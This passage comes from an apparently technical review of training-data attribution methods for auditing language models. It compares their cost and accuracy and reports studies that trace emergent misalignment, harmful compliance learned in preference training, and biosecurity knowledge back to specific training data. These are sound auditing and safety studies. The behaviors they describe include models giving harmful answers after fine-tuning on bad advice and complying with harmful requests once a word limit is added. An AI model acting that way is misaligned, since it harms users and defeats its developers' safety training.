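φ(subset) ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the examples i in the subset.

The coefficient wᵢ is the estimated effect of example i. The method accounts for everything that happens during training, including the optimizer and nonlinear changes, but it requires many training runs and assumes that the effects of examples are additive.

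*STRIDE*, published in June 2026, replaces the retrained models with a cheaper imitation. It freezes the original model and trains a small network to convert the activations in one layer into a short list of numbers, B(h). For each subset k, it also learns a matrix aₖ, called a steering operator, that turns this list into a change in the model's outputs:

new outputs = original outputs + B(h)aₖ.

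STRIDE trains each operator to make the text in its own subset more probable, leave predictions on other text unchanged, and produce effects that add up across subsets. To attribute an answer, it applies each operator and records how the loss changes. It then searches for a small set of training examples that would explain these changes, using a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero.

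In the largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million training examples. Recovering so many coefficients from 1,000 measurements is possible only if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. According to the theory behind the method, the number of measurements needed to recover k influential examples out of n is proportional to k log(n/k). That expression is about 617 for 50 influential examples but about 70,000 for 10,000 of them. STRIDE is therefore poorly suited to tracing an objective that came from thousands of documents, each with a small effect.

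In its developers' tests on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE was over 12 times as fast as the strongest competing methods. However, its operators learn from the text in each subset, not from a model retrained on that subset, so the link to actual retraining is indirect. STRIDE can also represent only effects that a small network can derive from one layer's activations, so it loses some of the independence from internal representations that makes influence functions attractive.

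### What current software can do

Quirke and colleagues report that Bergson, on a single machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, could run a plain gradient comparison on a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter one. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model using four of Nvidia's newer H200 chips. With EK-FAC, their library scored 5.6 training sequences per second on that model, 84 on a 7-billion-parameter model and 337 on a 500-million-parameter one. Each sequence was 512 tokens long.

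The 110-billion-parameter test was small, with 512 training sequences and four queries. It also relied on projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers. At the same speed, scoring 260,000 sequences would take about 13 hours. Scoring six trillion tokens of pretraining data would take about 66 years, or three months with 256 such machines. These are rough extrapolations, partly because the measured time includes estimating the curvature, which an auditor would do only once. Based on these estimates, auditing one fine-tuning stage now seems practical even for a very large model, while fully searching the pretraining data still seems to be a major project.

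Methods that follow the training run are still limited to smaller models. Liu and colleagues compared several methods on one Nvidia B200 chip, with a limit of one terabyte of disk space. Each model had trained on 512 sequences of 128 tokens in 16 steps. The table shows the time, in seconds, needed to attribute 64 queries, excluding training.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
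|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, projected | 15 | 50 | 126 |
| EK-FAC, full size | 17 | 447 | 3,444 |
| TrackStar | 34 | 289 | 368 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer | 10 | 51 | 73 |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | 1,137 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| SOURCE | 846 | 28,026 | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |

The times for AdamW-influence with 512 weights per layer cover ten separate selections. Some of the differences in time reflect the software rather than the methods. The EK-FAC and AdamW-influence results come from Liu and colleagues' library, and the others come from Bergson. On the two smaller models, Bergson's version of full-size EK-FAC took about ten times as long as Liu and colleagues' version. Even so, SOURCE took almost eight hours to attribute a 16-step run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

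Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method that comes closest to differentiating through the whole training run within the budget, since in their tests MAGIC predicted the effects of retraining far better than the methods that use less compute. For a large model, an auditor could narrow down the data with a method that needs little compute, fine-tune a smaller model or an adapter on what remains, and then apply a more exact method. All the methods in the table below require the training data.

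| Method | Other access required | Main cost | What it approximates or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient comparison | Final weights | One gradient per example | Ignores curvature and the course of training |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | One gradient per example, plus curvature matrices larger than the layers themselves | Ignores interactions between layers and most correlations within them |
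| TrackStar | Final weights and estimates of typical gradient size | One gradient per example, plus storage for a projected index | Adds projection error and discards the size of each gradient |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Ignores curvature and the effects of later training |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints and learning rates | Curvature and gradients for each segment of the run | Treats each segment as constant |
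| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimizer state from every step | Three times the memory and computation of the SGD version | Assumes small changes and usually tracks only some of the weights |
| MAGIC | Control of a training run that can be repeated exactly | A backward pass through the whole run for each query | Assumes that a derivative predicts the effect of removal |
| Datamodels | Training code | Many retrained models | Assumes that the effects of examples add up |
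| STRIDE | Final weights | Training a steering operator for each subset | Imitates retraining and assumes that few examples matter |

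## How accurate the estimates are

An influence score is a prediction about a model that nobody has trained, so the direct way to check it is to train that model. The results of published checks vary widely. EK-FAC scores for GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.26 with retraining results in one test and 0.66 in another. The two tests measured different things, and neither used a model close in size to those an auditor would most want to examine.

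### Ways to measure accuracy

For a linear datamodeling score, researchers train many models on random subsets of the training data and measure the query φ on each one. The attribution method predicts φ for each model by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measurements, usually averaged over several queries. If there are n models, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's predicted and actual rank, the correlation is

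ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, if a method ranks four models correctly except for swapping the middle two, Σ dᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

This score can underrate a method that finds the documents an auditor needs. Suppose that ten documents each raise φ by 1, that 10,000 others have no effect, and that a method scores every document correctly apart from a random error of about 0.1. The ten documents will rank first by a wide margin. But a random half of the data contains about 5,000 irrelevant documents, and the errors in their scores add up, so the correlation between predicted and actual φ would be only about 0.3. The score can also overrate a method that predicts most of the variation in φ correctly but misjudges a handful of important documents.

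A second approach is to remove one example at a time and compare its score with the leave-one-out effect, which is the quantity the formula is supposed to estimate. The effect of one example is so small that random differences between training runs can hide it, so researchers often replay the original run with the same starting weights and data order, omitting only that example from its batch. The result describes the example's effect in that particular run.

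Researchers can also check whether a method recovers documents that they already know or assume to be important. A common measure is precision in the top ten, the share of the ten highest-scoring documents that are labeled as important. This requires no retraining, so it works for large models, but it depends on the labels, and the measure doesn't count documents that influenced the model but that nobody labeled.

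In a retraining check, researchers remove the highest-scoring data, train the model again, and compare the change in behavior with the change from removing random data. This tests whether the top group matters as a whole, but not whether the method ranked the documents within it correctly or missed other influential ones.

### Two tests on language models

Quirke and colleagues calculated linear datamodeling scores for four of the methods in Bergson. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 50 test passages as queries and compared the methods' predictions with results from 400 retrained models.

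Liu and colleagues instead measured leave-one-out effects on GPT-2 and two larger models. They replayed each short training run from their timing comparison 50 times, each time omitting one randomly chosen sequence out of 512. For each of 64 test passages, they compared the scores of the 50 omitted sequences with the resulting changes in loss.

In the table, the first column of results comes from the test with 400 retrained models and the other three come from the replays.

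| Method | GPT-2, random subsets | GPT-2, replays | Qwen2.5-1.5B, replays | Olmo 3 7B, replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.83 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| AdamW-influence, all weights | Not tested | 0.85 | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 weights per layer | Not tested | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 weights per layer | Not tested | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
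| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.28 | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, full size | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| EK-FAC, projected | Not tested | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Given any two of the 400 retrained models, EK-FAC's correlation of 0.26 means that it correctly predicts which has the higher φ about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MAGIC's correlation of 0.98 corresponds to about 94%. Both percentages assume that the predictions and measurements roughly follow a bell curve.

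MAGIC's result also shows that the other methods scored low because they missed predictable effects, not because of random noise. No method can predict noise, so a correlation of 0.98 means that noise can explain at most about 4% of the variation among the retrained models.

The two GPT-2 columns are not comparable. Random subsets change much of the training data at once, so that test depends on whether the effects of many examples add up as predicted, while each replay omits only one sequence. The replayed run was also extremely short, with 16 updates on 65,536 tokens at a low learning rate, so the parameters had little opportunity to leave the region where a local formula is accurate. Liu and colleagues also ran Bergson's version of EK-FAC on GPT-2 and got a correlation of 0.68, so the software does not explain the gap.

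The replays give only weak evidence that attribution becomes less accurate as models grow. The three models differ in family and earlier training as well as size. Each correlation also relies on the same 50 omitted sequences, so a difference as small as that between 0.43 and 0.40 is hard to distinguish from chance. AdamW-influence with 8,192 weights per layer lost much less accuracy than SOURCE did between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and almost none between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of the decline may therefore come from particular approximations.

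### Learning rates and long training runs

Deng and colleagues studied the errors of methods that follow the training run, again by replaying runs with one example omitted. Some errors came from describing the training procedure wrongly, such as assuming SGD when the developer used AdamW, and others came from treating each update as linear. Rounding and other small inconsistencies in the hardware contributed little.

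The table shows the average correlation at the highest and lowest learning rates that the researchers tried for each model.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
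| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Even with the right optimizer, a high learning rate could make the scores nearly useless. On the image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly for batches near the end of training, and less well for earlier ones. Examples from a late fine-tuning stage with a low learning rate are therefore the easiest to score accurately.

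Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate these errors without retraining. Let p be the change that the method predicts in the parameters at some step as a result of omitting the example. The new error in weight i at that step is roughly proportional to

η(‖p‖²/√vᵢ + (Hp)ᵢ²/vᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian for that step's batch, and vᵢ is AdamW's running average of the weight's squared gradients. Both terms grow with the square of p, so doubling the predicted change quadruples the error. An estimate built from these terms had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors on two small image classifiers. If the same held for language models, an auditor could use it to identify the scores that deserve the least trust.

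### Randomness between runs

Two runs on identical data produce different models if their starting weights or the order of their examples differ. This limits how well any method can appear to perform. Suppose the leave-one-out effects of different documents vary by about 0.001, and repeating the same run changes φ by about 0.01. Even a perfect method's estimates would then have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the results of single retrainings. Researchers would have to average more than 400 runs for each document to raise that correlation to 0.9.

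Replaying the original run avoids this problem but measures a document's effect only in that run. The document might have mattered there because it happened to appear just before some important change, and have no consistent effect in other runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence over the distribution of models that a training procedure could produce. This suits a developer deciding which data to leave out next time, who needs to know the usual effect of removing it, but an auditor investigating one released model may care most about the run that produced it. Quirke and colleagues suggest averaging scores over several training runs to improve accuracy, but an outside auditor usually has only one finished model.

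### A controlled test with grammar and facts

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that started from the training data. They chose a property they could locate in a corpus, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on the full corpus and another without the sentences that had the property. If only the first model learned the pattern, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

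The researchers used a parser to label the grammar of every sentence in a corpus of openly licensed English text, then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of it. To test each grammatical pattern, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. For attribution, they kept only the pairs that the model trained on the full text got right and the model trained on filtered text got wrong. They then ranked a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

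The table gives the results for the largest model. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model preferred the correct sentence. Precision is the share of the best influence method's ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect examples | Accuracy with and without the data | Precision | Compared with word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98% and 91% | 86% | Better |
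| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 59% and 45% | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86% and 54% | At most 51% | Better |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75% and 50% | 30% | Much worse |

The researchers matched words with BM25, the keyword search that Chang and colleagues had also tested. It found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, probably because "himself" and "herself" were the only words that differed between the two sentences. An auditor who can define a pattern with a short list of words may not need gradients to find it.

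A contrast query was essential for only two patterns, reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. An auditor can't know in advance whether a suspected objective will need one, so it makes sense to use a contrast query whenever a suitable alternative answer exists.

Facts were harder to isolate and to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts that appeared reasonably often in the data fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on the openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for another trained on Wikipedia. Only 52 facts in the first case and 261 in the second were learned with these sentences in the data but not without them. For those facts, the best influence method had a precision of 35% and 26%, respectively. Removing data sometimes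 helped, since a model that had never seen "Warsaw", for example, could no longer mistake it for the capital of the Czech Republic.

BM25 did worse than influence functions on facts in this comparison, but the contrast put it at a disadvantage. When the two sentences differ only in the answer, subtracting their keyword scores cancels out every other word. BM25 improved substantially with the correct sentence alone, which is closer to how an auditor would use it. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact.

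Many of the sentences that counted as errors were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" with a masculine word. For the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Such sentences could have made the correct answer more likely by making its name more familiar. Fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%. The researchers attribute these to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a name in a very short text.

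The experiment cannot show how many of these sentences had real influence. The researchers chose which sentences to remove before retraining by a known property rather than by score, so they did not test the high-scoring sentences outside the known set. They also trained only one model for each setting, so the experiment does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

### Comparison with simpler methods

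Attribution takes much more computation than a keyword search or a classifier, so an auditor should know when it performs better. *DATE-LM* compares several methods on the same practical tasks. In one task, each method selected instruction data to improve a model's score on a particular test, and the model, which had 8 billion parameters, was then trained on that data. Random selection gave average scores of 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Selection by gradient similarity gave 58.4, 57.8 and 65.5, though it needed 11 times as much computation. LESS, another attribution method, also did no better than random selection.

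Finding unsafe examples in a dataset is closer to an audit than selecting useful data is. The benchmark mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each method had to find them using similar unsafe examples as queries. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score below 0.01. In the harder version, the ordinary data included refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe examples but contain safe answers.

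| Method | Ordinary data | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of internal representations, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often failed to distinguish refusing a request from complying with it. This would be a serious error in an audit, because the auditor would blame the data meant to prevent the behavior. A query that subtracts the effect on a refusal might reduce the problem, but the benchmark did not include one. WildGuard did well because its developers knew what kind of text it should find, but no such classifier exists for an objective that nobody has identified yet.

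Gradient similarity had a clearer advantage over keyword search in tracing facts when the benchmark replaced names in the training documents with related but incorrect ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The replacements taught the model a false fact and removed the clues that keyword search relies on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the top 50 results contained 63% of the relevant documents with gradient similarity, 63% with a comparison of internal representations, and 31% with the keyword search method BM25.

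Methods with similar success rates can rank the data differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The rankings from gradient methods were almost uncorrelated with those from text embeddings, which represent a document's meaning as a list of numbers. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against using one type of method to narrow down the data for another.

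Even two closely related methods, influence functions and plain gradient similarity, had a negligible rank correlation. The scores of one could often be used to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher, but this prediction allowed the order to be reversed for each query, so it does not show that the methods agreed about which documents promote a behavior and which suppress it. Agreement between methods may also reflect a shared error, and when they disagree, the comparison does not show which one is wrong.

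### The negative result of 2024

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2024) is the best-known challenge to this approach and concludes that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and benign examples. They then checked whether the training example with the highest influence score for a harmful answer was itself harmful.

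When half of the data was harmful, the three gradient-based methods succeeded 83% to 95% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they succeeded at most 7% of the time on Llama 2, which is no better than chance, and 10% to 21% on Mistral. Comparing internal representations succeeded at least 96% of the time on both models. The gradient-based methods also did poorly at matching sentences with training examples that expressed the same emotion, though they did well at matching types of arithmetic problems.

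Later work suggests that the title's question was too broad. The study did not test EK-FAC, methods that follow the training run, or queries that use contrasts. It also compared gradients without scaling them to the same length. In *DATE-LM*, where a much smaller proportion of the data was unsafe, scaling raised the detection score for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.57. The study measured success by whether the top example belonged to the expected category, and did not retrain the model to check whether examples from other categories had real effects.

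Retraining checks have since shown that influence scores can identify data that changes a language model's behavior, as in the experiments by Kowal and colleagues. But, as earlier work found, gradient methods can still fail when the relevant data is rare or resembles harmless data, and comparing representations is often more accurate at finding examples that look like the query. The 2024 results are therefore a good reason to distrust an untested attribution setup, but not to dismiss influence functions.

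### The gap at frontier scale

Researchers can now compute influence scores for much larger models than they have validated them on. When Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model, they measured only speed and memory use. Grosse and colleagues inspected the most influential texts for a 52-billion-parameter model but did not retrain it without those texts. Both studies show that the calculation is feasible, and the second also shows that the output often looks sensible.

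Among these accuracy tests, the retraining check with the most fine-tuning data is the MAGIC experiment on biosecurity knowledge, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens. Quirke and colleagues retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. Kowal and colleagues also retrained at the fine-tuning stage, using a slightly larger model with 8 billion parameters.

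Sindlinger and colleagues ran the largest check for training from scratch, on 5.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 1,000 times as much text. Chang and colleagues tested a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model without retraining it.

None of these tests covered preference training or reinforcement learning, although Parikh's results suggest that models acquire many of their slanted recommendations during preference training. Preference training uses a different loss, and removing one example from a reinforcement learning run would also change the data that the model generates afterward. Estimates that are accurate for ordinary fine-tuning may therefore not be accurate for either method.

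The published results also don't support reliable extrapolation to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The replays by Liu and colleagues suggest EK-FAC may become less accurate in larger models, whereas the texts Grosse and colleagues found became more relevant as models grew. Both could be true, since a method might find more relevant documents and still poorly predict the effect of removing them.

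The missing evidence would be easier to gather for late training stages than for pretraining. One preference-training job for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost roughly $2,300, so 400 retrained models would cost about $920,000. Repeating the entire training process 400 times would cost about $1.1 billion. A simple retraining check needs only two more preference-training jobs, one without the highest-scoring pairs and one without an equal number of random pairs, and would cost less than $5,000. Any company that trains such models could afford to repeat both jobs with several random seeds.

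## Tracing bad behavior to post-training data

Post-training, which follows pretraining, often uses datasets small enough that researchers can edit them, retrain the model and see whether a behavior changes. The clearest successes of attribution on language models come from such experiments.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Paulo and colleagues summarize earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on buggy code, incorrect medical advice or records of cheating on tasks gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets had no comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone does not cause the harmful answers. Models also stayed well behaved when the training prompts explained that the bad code was for educational use. One explanation is that a pretrained model can already imitate a malicious character, and that fine-tuning on bad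 answers strengthens this character because such a character would plausibly write them.

The behavior suits a test of attribution because it bears so little resemblance to the training data. Researchers might train a model on bad career advice and then ask what it would do as ruler of the world, or how to put out burning oil. A keyword search would find little to connect the answers to the training examples. The effect is also large. The judge rated more than 95% of Olmo 3 7B's answers aligned before the extra fine-tuning and over 40% misaligned afterward. Retraining also takes little compute, because one pass through 5,900 short examples in batches of 16 is about 370 steps and the researchers trained only an adapter.

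### Removing the most and least influential advice

In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues published the most thorough study of which examples cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned the supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B on bad advice about careers, cars or education. They then scored each training example against their judge-weighted query, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, and retrained. Each condition had 12 runs, one for each combination of four sets of starting weights and three data orders. An answer counted as misaligned if the judge scored it below 3 on a scale from 0 to 9.

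With all the career advice in the training data, the misalignment rate was about 45%, and removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed it. The table shows the rate after removing 20% selected using either EK-FAC or WildGuard, the harmful-text classifier that did well in *DATE-LM*.

| Examples removed | Ranked by EK-FAC influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 20% | About 40% | Little change |
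| Lowest-scoring 20% | Almost 55% | About 47% |

The five-point drop came from removing a fifth of the data, which left 4,720 examples of bad advice. Training on just 295 examples chosen at random, 5% of the data, made a model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset did. With data this redundant, removing a fifth could not have eliminated the behavior, however good the ranking.

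Training on only the selected examples avoids this problem and shows much larger differences. One selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another produced only 20%. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each group. Compared with random examples, the top group raised the rate by about 20 percentage points and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. The groups in between roughly followed the same trend. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary retraining check because it tests the whole ranking.

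The scores partly reflect how strongly an example teaches the narrow task, not only how far its effects spread. One of the most influential answers told a paralegal who hoped to move into technology to learn only outdated programming languages or get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential told a business analyst moving into sales to read about negotiation and practice pitches with friends, which is not bad advice. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced the share of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%.

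### Why a harmful example is not always an influential one

WildGuard classified every one of these training examples as unsafe, so the researchers had to rank them by its confidence. To give it a fairer test, they mixed equal amounts of good and bad career advice. WildGuard then scored a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. But removing EK-FAC's top 20% reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though EK-FAC's group contained fewer bad examples. This small difference suggests that some bad examples matter more than others in ways that a harmfulness score doesn't measure, though WildGuard takes much less compute to run.

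What makes an example influential is unclear. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence did. An example's length and the model's loss on it had almost no predictive value. An auditor could therefore use the influence ranking to change the model without knowing what the top examples have in common.

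The ranking also depends on the model. All the models tested, from the Olmo, Qwen and Llama families, became misaligned on the same data. Rankings from different runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. Scores from another model still helped to filter Olmo's data, but usually less than Olmo's own scores did. Rankings from models in the same family did not agree more reliably than rankings from different families. This is a problem for auditors who want to save money by computing the scores on a smaller model.

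A second test was less favorable to influence functions. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, as a preliminary check for a study of more diffuse behaviors. They then used each of several rankings to choose half of the mixture to remove, and retrained on the other half.

| Ranking method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
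|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The rate was 18.7% with no removal. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is unconvincing because each rate comes from 800 answers, and sampling error alone could easily produce a two-point difference. The judge did best because the bad data was easy to recognize by reading. Paulo and colleagues removed only the extremes of their ranking, while removing half the data also depends on the middle, where scores are less certain. This may explain some of the disagreement, but both tests suggest an auditor should try reading the data with a language model before computing gradients.

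### A behavior that nobody planted

In both studies, the researchers had added the bad data themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, instead investigated a behavior that arose on its own in Olmo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference training, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the user added an instruction such as a limit of 50 words. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

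The method compares changes in activations. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the model refused before preference training and answered afterward. They ran both answers through the earlier model and averaged its activations over each answer. Subtracting the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer gives a vector, and the mean of the 150 vectors is the probe, v. Each preference pair gets a similar vector,

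d = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer),

where a is again the earlier model's average activation. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between v and d. Kowal and colleagues derived similar scores as approximations of Concept Influence.

To check the probe, the researchers added the vector v to the earlier model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction, so the vector had captured this particular behavior rather than a general willingness to do harm. In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected answer refused.

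Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated preference training. They measured the rate of harmful answers on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 answers to each.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

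Removing the pairs did not lower the model's scores on mathematics or instruction following, and did not make it refuse harmless requests more often. Swapping the answers slightly lowered its mathematics score.

The loss function helps to explain why swapping works better than removal. In standard direct preference optimization, the loss on a pair is −log σ(βm), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), β is a constant, and m is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the accepted answer than that of the rejected one. At the start m is zero, and the gradient is

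∇ℓ = −(β/2)[∇log p(accepted) − ∇log p(rejected)].

Removing the pair eliminates this gradient and swapping its answers reverses it, so to a first approximation swapping changes the behavior twice as much. Removal already reduced the behavior by more than 50%, so swapping could not double the measured reduction.

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced the behavior more than two alternatives did, but both alternatives did better when they removed the fewest pairs tested. One alternative was a language-model judge, which cost $500 to run. The other was a version of LESS, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature and took 128 hours on an H100, compared with 12 for the probe. The experiment provides a retraining check for preference training, but it does not show how EK-FAC, which does correct for curvature, would have performed.

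Building the probe required examples of the behavior. To look for unknown behaviors, Xiao and Aranguri compared random user prompts with random preference pairs and grouped those with similar vectors. Some groups reflected changes in formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and answered afterward. In one of these two groups, the accepted answers were refusals, so training on those pairs should have taught the model to refuse. The researchers do not claim that this technique alone would have found the original behavior, but it is one of the few attempts to start an investigation without knowing which behavior to look for.

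### Locating knowledge within documents

Attribution can also score units smaller than a document, such as the individual tokens in the biosecurity experiment by Quirke and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model whose developers had strongly filtered biosecurity knowledge out of its pretraining data, so most of what it learned about the subject should have come from fine-tuning. About 85% of the fine-tuning data came from a collection of text on hazardous topics, and the rest from the model's original training mix. The query was the loss on multiple-choice questions.

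Removing the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, about 21 times as much as removing random tokens did. The change is still small in absolute terms. If the loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer, a rise of 0.062 lowers that probability by about 6%. As with the bad advice, the model probably learned much of the same material from the rest of the data. Using MAGIC was practical because the run had only about 990 steps.

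Token scores would be useful for investigating a hidden objective because a long document may contain only one relevant sentence. They would also let a developer delete or rewrite that sentence and keep the rest.

### Controlling a behavior and explaining it

These retraining checks are much better evidence of a cause than a list of plausible documents. But in each one, the researchers already knew which behavior to look for and could measure it. They also studied only one late stage of training, so they could not tell what pretraining had contributed. If emergent misalignment strengthens a malicious character that the model could already imitate, the bad advice explains why the character appeared but not where the model learned it.

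The experiments also do not show that the models had objectives. Olmo 2's compliance can be explained simply, without assuming a further goal, because the preference data rewarded compliance with some harmful requests. Removing or reversing the preference pairs that did so reduced the compliance, which supports this explanation. An auditor might value such a result as much as the discovery of a hidden objective, since it identifies an ordinary cause of alarming behavior. For the bad advice, the filtering results are consistent with a malicious character, but also with other explanations of why the training generalized so broadly.

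### When the examples are the model's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training examples, and the score decides what it learns from them. In a simple version, the loss on an attempt y at a prompt x is

ℓ = −A log p(y | x),

where A, the advantage, is the attempt's score minus the score expected for that prompt. One training step with learning rate η then changes the query φ by about

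ηA ∇φᵀ∇log p(y | x).

Suppose a model answers a question about banks twice. The grader gives 8 points to the answer that recommends Corvin Bank and 4 to the one that recommends the credit union. The average is 6, so the advantages (score minus average) are 2 and −2. Training makes the Corvin answer more likely and the credit union answer less likely, so both answers promote favoritism toward Corvin, even the one that recommended the credit union. If another grader reversed the scores, both answers would reduce that favoritism. An auditor who reads the answers without their scores could easily blame the wrong ones.

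The same formula can assign influence to other parts of the process. Adding up the scores of all attempts in one environment (a type of task together with its grader) estimates how much that environment contributed. The auditor can also ask about a single grading decision. Let gᵢ be ∇φᵀ∇log p(yᵢ | x) for attempt i, and suppose the expected score is the average over all attempts at the same prompt. Giving attempt i one more point raises its own advantage but slightly lowers the others, so φ changes in proportion to

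gᵢ − ḡ,

where ḡ is the average of g over those attempts. The extra point promotes the behavior if attempt i promotes it more than the average attempt does.

Testing the grader directly may be simpler. OpenAI compared the rewards for outputs with and without creature words, which required no gradients, but the investigators first had to guess which feature to test.

### Attribution within one round of training

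Leaving out an attempt also changes the answers the model later writes and trains on. Influence functions miss this effect because they assume a fixed dataset. Differentiating through the training run does not directly solve this, because sampling an answer is not differentiable.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided this problem by studying one round of training at a time. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the model can change in a round. In each round, the model collects a batch of experience and then trains on it. Using a version of TracIn, they estimated how much each record in the batch contributed to that round's update. One query was the log-probability of a particular action, and another was an estimate of the total reward the model would earn.

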